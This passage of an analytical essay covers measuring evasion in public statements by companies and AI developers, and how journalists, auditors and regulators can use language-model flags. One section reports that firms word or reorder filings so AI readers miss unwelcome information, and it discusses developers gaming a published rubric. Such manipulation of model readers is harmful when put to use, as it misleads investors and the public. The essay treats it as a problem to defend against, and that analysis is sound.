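Executives also seem to adapt their speech. In 43,462 recordings of earnings calls from 2010 to 2016, Cao and colleagues found that managers sounded more positive at companies that expected more machine readers. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the word lists because it doesn't compare speech before and after a new tool appeared.

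Language models have made adaptation much easier. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by September 2024 language models had written or substantially modified about 24% of the text in press releases on one distribution service and about 16% on another. The estimates had levelled off by then, though perhaps only because the models' writing had become harder to recognise. *AI in the Financial System* (2026), a guide by the law firm KJK, describes companies using generative AI for more sensitive documents. The chip maker ON Semiconductor drafts large parts of its financial reports with it, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise is piloting a system that writes first drafts of financial statements and helps staff anticipate analysts' questions.

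Drafting a text with a model is different from tuning it to get a favourable reading from one. IR Magazine's *How AI can help you prepare your earnings transcript* describes an older case that is closer to tuning, in which the insurer Sun Life ran its executives' prepared remarks through a tone analyser before earnings calls. The software marked much of the text as fearful, which staff decided was normal for an insurer. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies, which it doesn't name, write filings so that AI models will miss or play down unwelcome information. Its example is a University of Chicago exercise in which Bradford Levy's students make models respond more favourably to a filing just by reordering its sections, because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document.

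An AI developer could easily score its own draft with a published rubric and revise it until the score improved. No study seems to have tested whether any developer does this. To guard against developers reordering sections to get a better score, a scorer can run the judge on the sections in several orders and read any passage whose label changes. Keeping the rubric secret would make gaming harder, but outsiders couldn't check the scores.

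A better defence is to work out the easiest way to improve a score before publishing the measure. The easiest way to improve a hedge count is to delete hedges. The easiest way around the phrase rules is to replace "I can't comment on that" with a smooth change of subject, which is worse for the listener. If a rubric gives credit for stating the date each test finished, the easiest honest way to score better is to give the dates. A developer could invent them, but false dates are a much greater legal risk than vague wording, and someone with the test logs can prove them wrong.

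### The developer that says nothing

Suppose one developer's staff took 200 safety questions in public last year and evaded 30, while another developer's staff took ten and evaded one. The first developer's evasion rate is 15% and the second's is 10%. A newspaper that ranked them by either evasion rate or number of evasions would be rewarding the second developer for avoiding interviews.

One remedy is to score a declined interview or an unanswered letter as a non-answer. This removes the reward for silence, but the scorer has to show that the question reached the right person and that the person had reasonable time to reply. It can also be unfair to a small company without a press office, or to one that ignored this scorer but answered the same question for someone else.

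Another option is to send every developer the same questions with the same deadline. The table shows what might happen if the two developers both received the same 20 questions.

| | Open developer | Quiet developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the information | 15 | 2 |
| Evaded covertly | 3 | 0 |
| Openly declined | 2 | 0 |
| Did not reply | 0 | 18 |
| Amount: share of all questions answered | 75% | 10% |
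| Clarity: share of replies free of covert evasion | 85% | 100% |

A fixed list of questions also means that no company looks evasive merely because hostile reporters interviewed it. The drawbacks are that lawyers will revise the written replies and nobody can follow up on the spot. The choice of questions can favour one company, and a list that stays the same for years will miss new risks. Before sending the list, the scorer should fill in any answers each developer has already published, so that a company doesn't lose points for declining to repeat itself.

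A third remedy, shown in the last two rows of the table, is to score amount and clarity separately. Karasan found that the number of concrete disclosures in company filings can rise while their share falls, so a scorer needs both measures.

Publishing separate scores leaves no single ranking for a headline, and the developer that answers few questions will advertise its 100% for clarity. Those drawbacks seem acceptable, especially if the scorer always prints the two scores together, along with the number of questions behind them. The most defensible comparison combines all three remedies: a fixed list of questions, a separate row for those that got no reply, and no overall total.

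### Three users, three tolerances for error

The same flag can be good enough for one purpose and far too weak for another.

| User | What a flag justifies | What it does not justify | Most costly mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Reading the answer and asking again | Writing that the speaker lied or hid something | Printing a false accusation |
| Auditor | Putting a claim on the list for testing | A finding that the claim is false | Leaving an important false claim untested |
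| Regulator | Asking for records or explanations | A penalty | Acting against a company on a false alarm |

A journalist preparing questions can tolerate many false flags because each takes only a minute to read, so a sensitive setting that catches most evasions is better than a cautious one. The journalist no longer needs the flag after reading the exchange and asking the head of safety again: "You said this was your most thoroughly tested model. Had all five tests finished before the release?"

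Printing the exact question and the full reply gives readers stronger evidence than any score, because they can see what the speaker left out. Before publication, the reporter should ask the company for the missing information and ask whether it has already provided that information elsewhere. A newspaper that wants to rank developers also needs to publish the rubric, all the labelled answers, the method's error rates on similar interviews, and the margin of error for each company's score.

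An auditor has limited hours for testing claims, so a false flag wastes time that could go to another claim, and missing a false claim may be worse. The claims tested shouldn't all be ones flagged as vague, because a direct statement can also be false. With time to test 20 claims, an auditor might take eight that the method flagged, eight specific claims that would matter most if they were false, and four at random. If, over several audits, the flagged claims turn out false or untestable no more often than the random ones, the flags aren't helping the auditor choose.

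For each claim, the audit report should give the exact wording, how the auditor chose it, the evidence, the verdict and the company's response. The report should also include the rubric and the error rates of the method that produced the flags. Claims that the auditor flagged but didn't test should appear as untested, with no suggestion that they are doubtful.

**A regulator** has the most power and so should require the most evidence before acting. Securities regulators have used text analysis for years, mostly to decide where to investigate. Their early results were mixed. Bauguess (2017) describes in *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* how SEC staff counted mentions of credit default swaps, a kind of insurance on debt, to see whether company filings contained early signs of the 2008 financial crisis. Mentions rose sharply only in 2009, when the crisis was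 already under way.

Bauguess, then the SEC's acting chief economist, reported more success with investment advisers. One program sorted their filings by topic and counted negative financial words, using Loughran and McDonald's work. A second combined those results with the outcomes of past inspections to predict which advisers were risky. In tests on past data, these programs were five times better than random at finding language that could merit a referral to enforcement staff. If that means a flagged filing was five times as likely as an average one to merit referral, and if 2% of all filings merited it, nine in ten flags would still be false alarms. Bauguess acknowledged that innocent conduct often explained a flag. The SEC used the results to decide which advisers to inspect first, and he said a prediction should never be the sole basis of an enforcement action.

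The SEC set up a task force in August 2025 to spread the use of AI, including for reviewing disclosures and detecting possible fraud, according to *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI Strategy, Governance, and the Discipline of Principles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has said that detection by an algorithm can't replace the judgement of commissioners and staff.

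Banking supervisors are also experimenting with language models. For *Utilising Generative AI Tools to Monitor Systemic Risks in Global Banking* (2025), research staff at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority used a language model to extract the risks that speakers discussed in more than 11,600 earnings-call transcripts from 520 banks. Warnings about US commercial property appeared before banks' loans on it deteriorated. The researchers recommend using the model alongside traditional tools.

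These examples support using text analysis to set priorities, but none of them involves scoring evasion. A regulator scoring AI developers' answers would be trying something new, so it should start with low-stakes decisions. A flag could justify a letter that quotes the statement and asks for specific records, such as the log of when each of the five tests ended. The regulator should also write to some developers that the method didn't flag, because otherwise a company could avoid scrutiny by saying very little. It makes sense to publish the rubric and error rates in advance but keep individual flags private until someone has examined the records, because investors may punish a company for a flag that turns out to be wrong.

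In all three cases, the company needs a real chance to reply. The scorer should send it the question, the answer, the label and the rule behind the label, and allow at least a week, as the transparency index did. If the company shows that it had already published the information, the scorer should correct the label and record the correction. If the company discloses the information only after seeing the draft label, the scorer should keep the label on the original answer and print the new disclosure and its date beside it.
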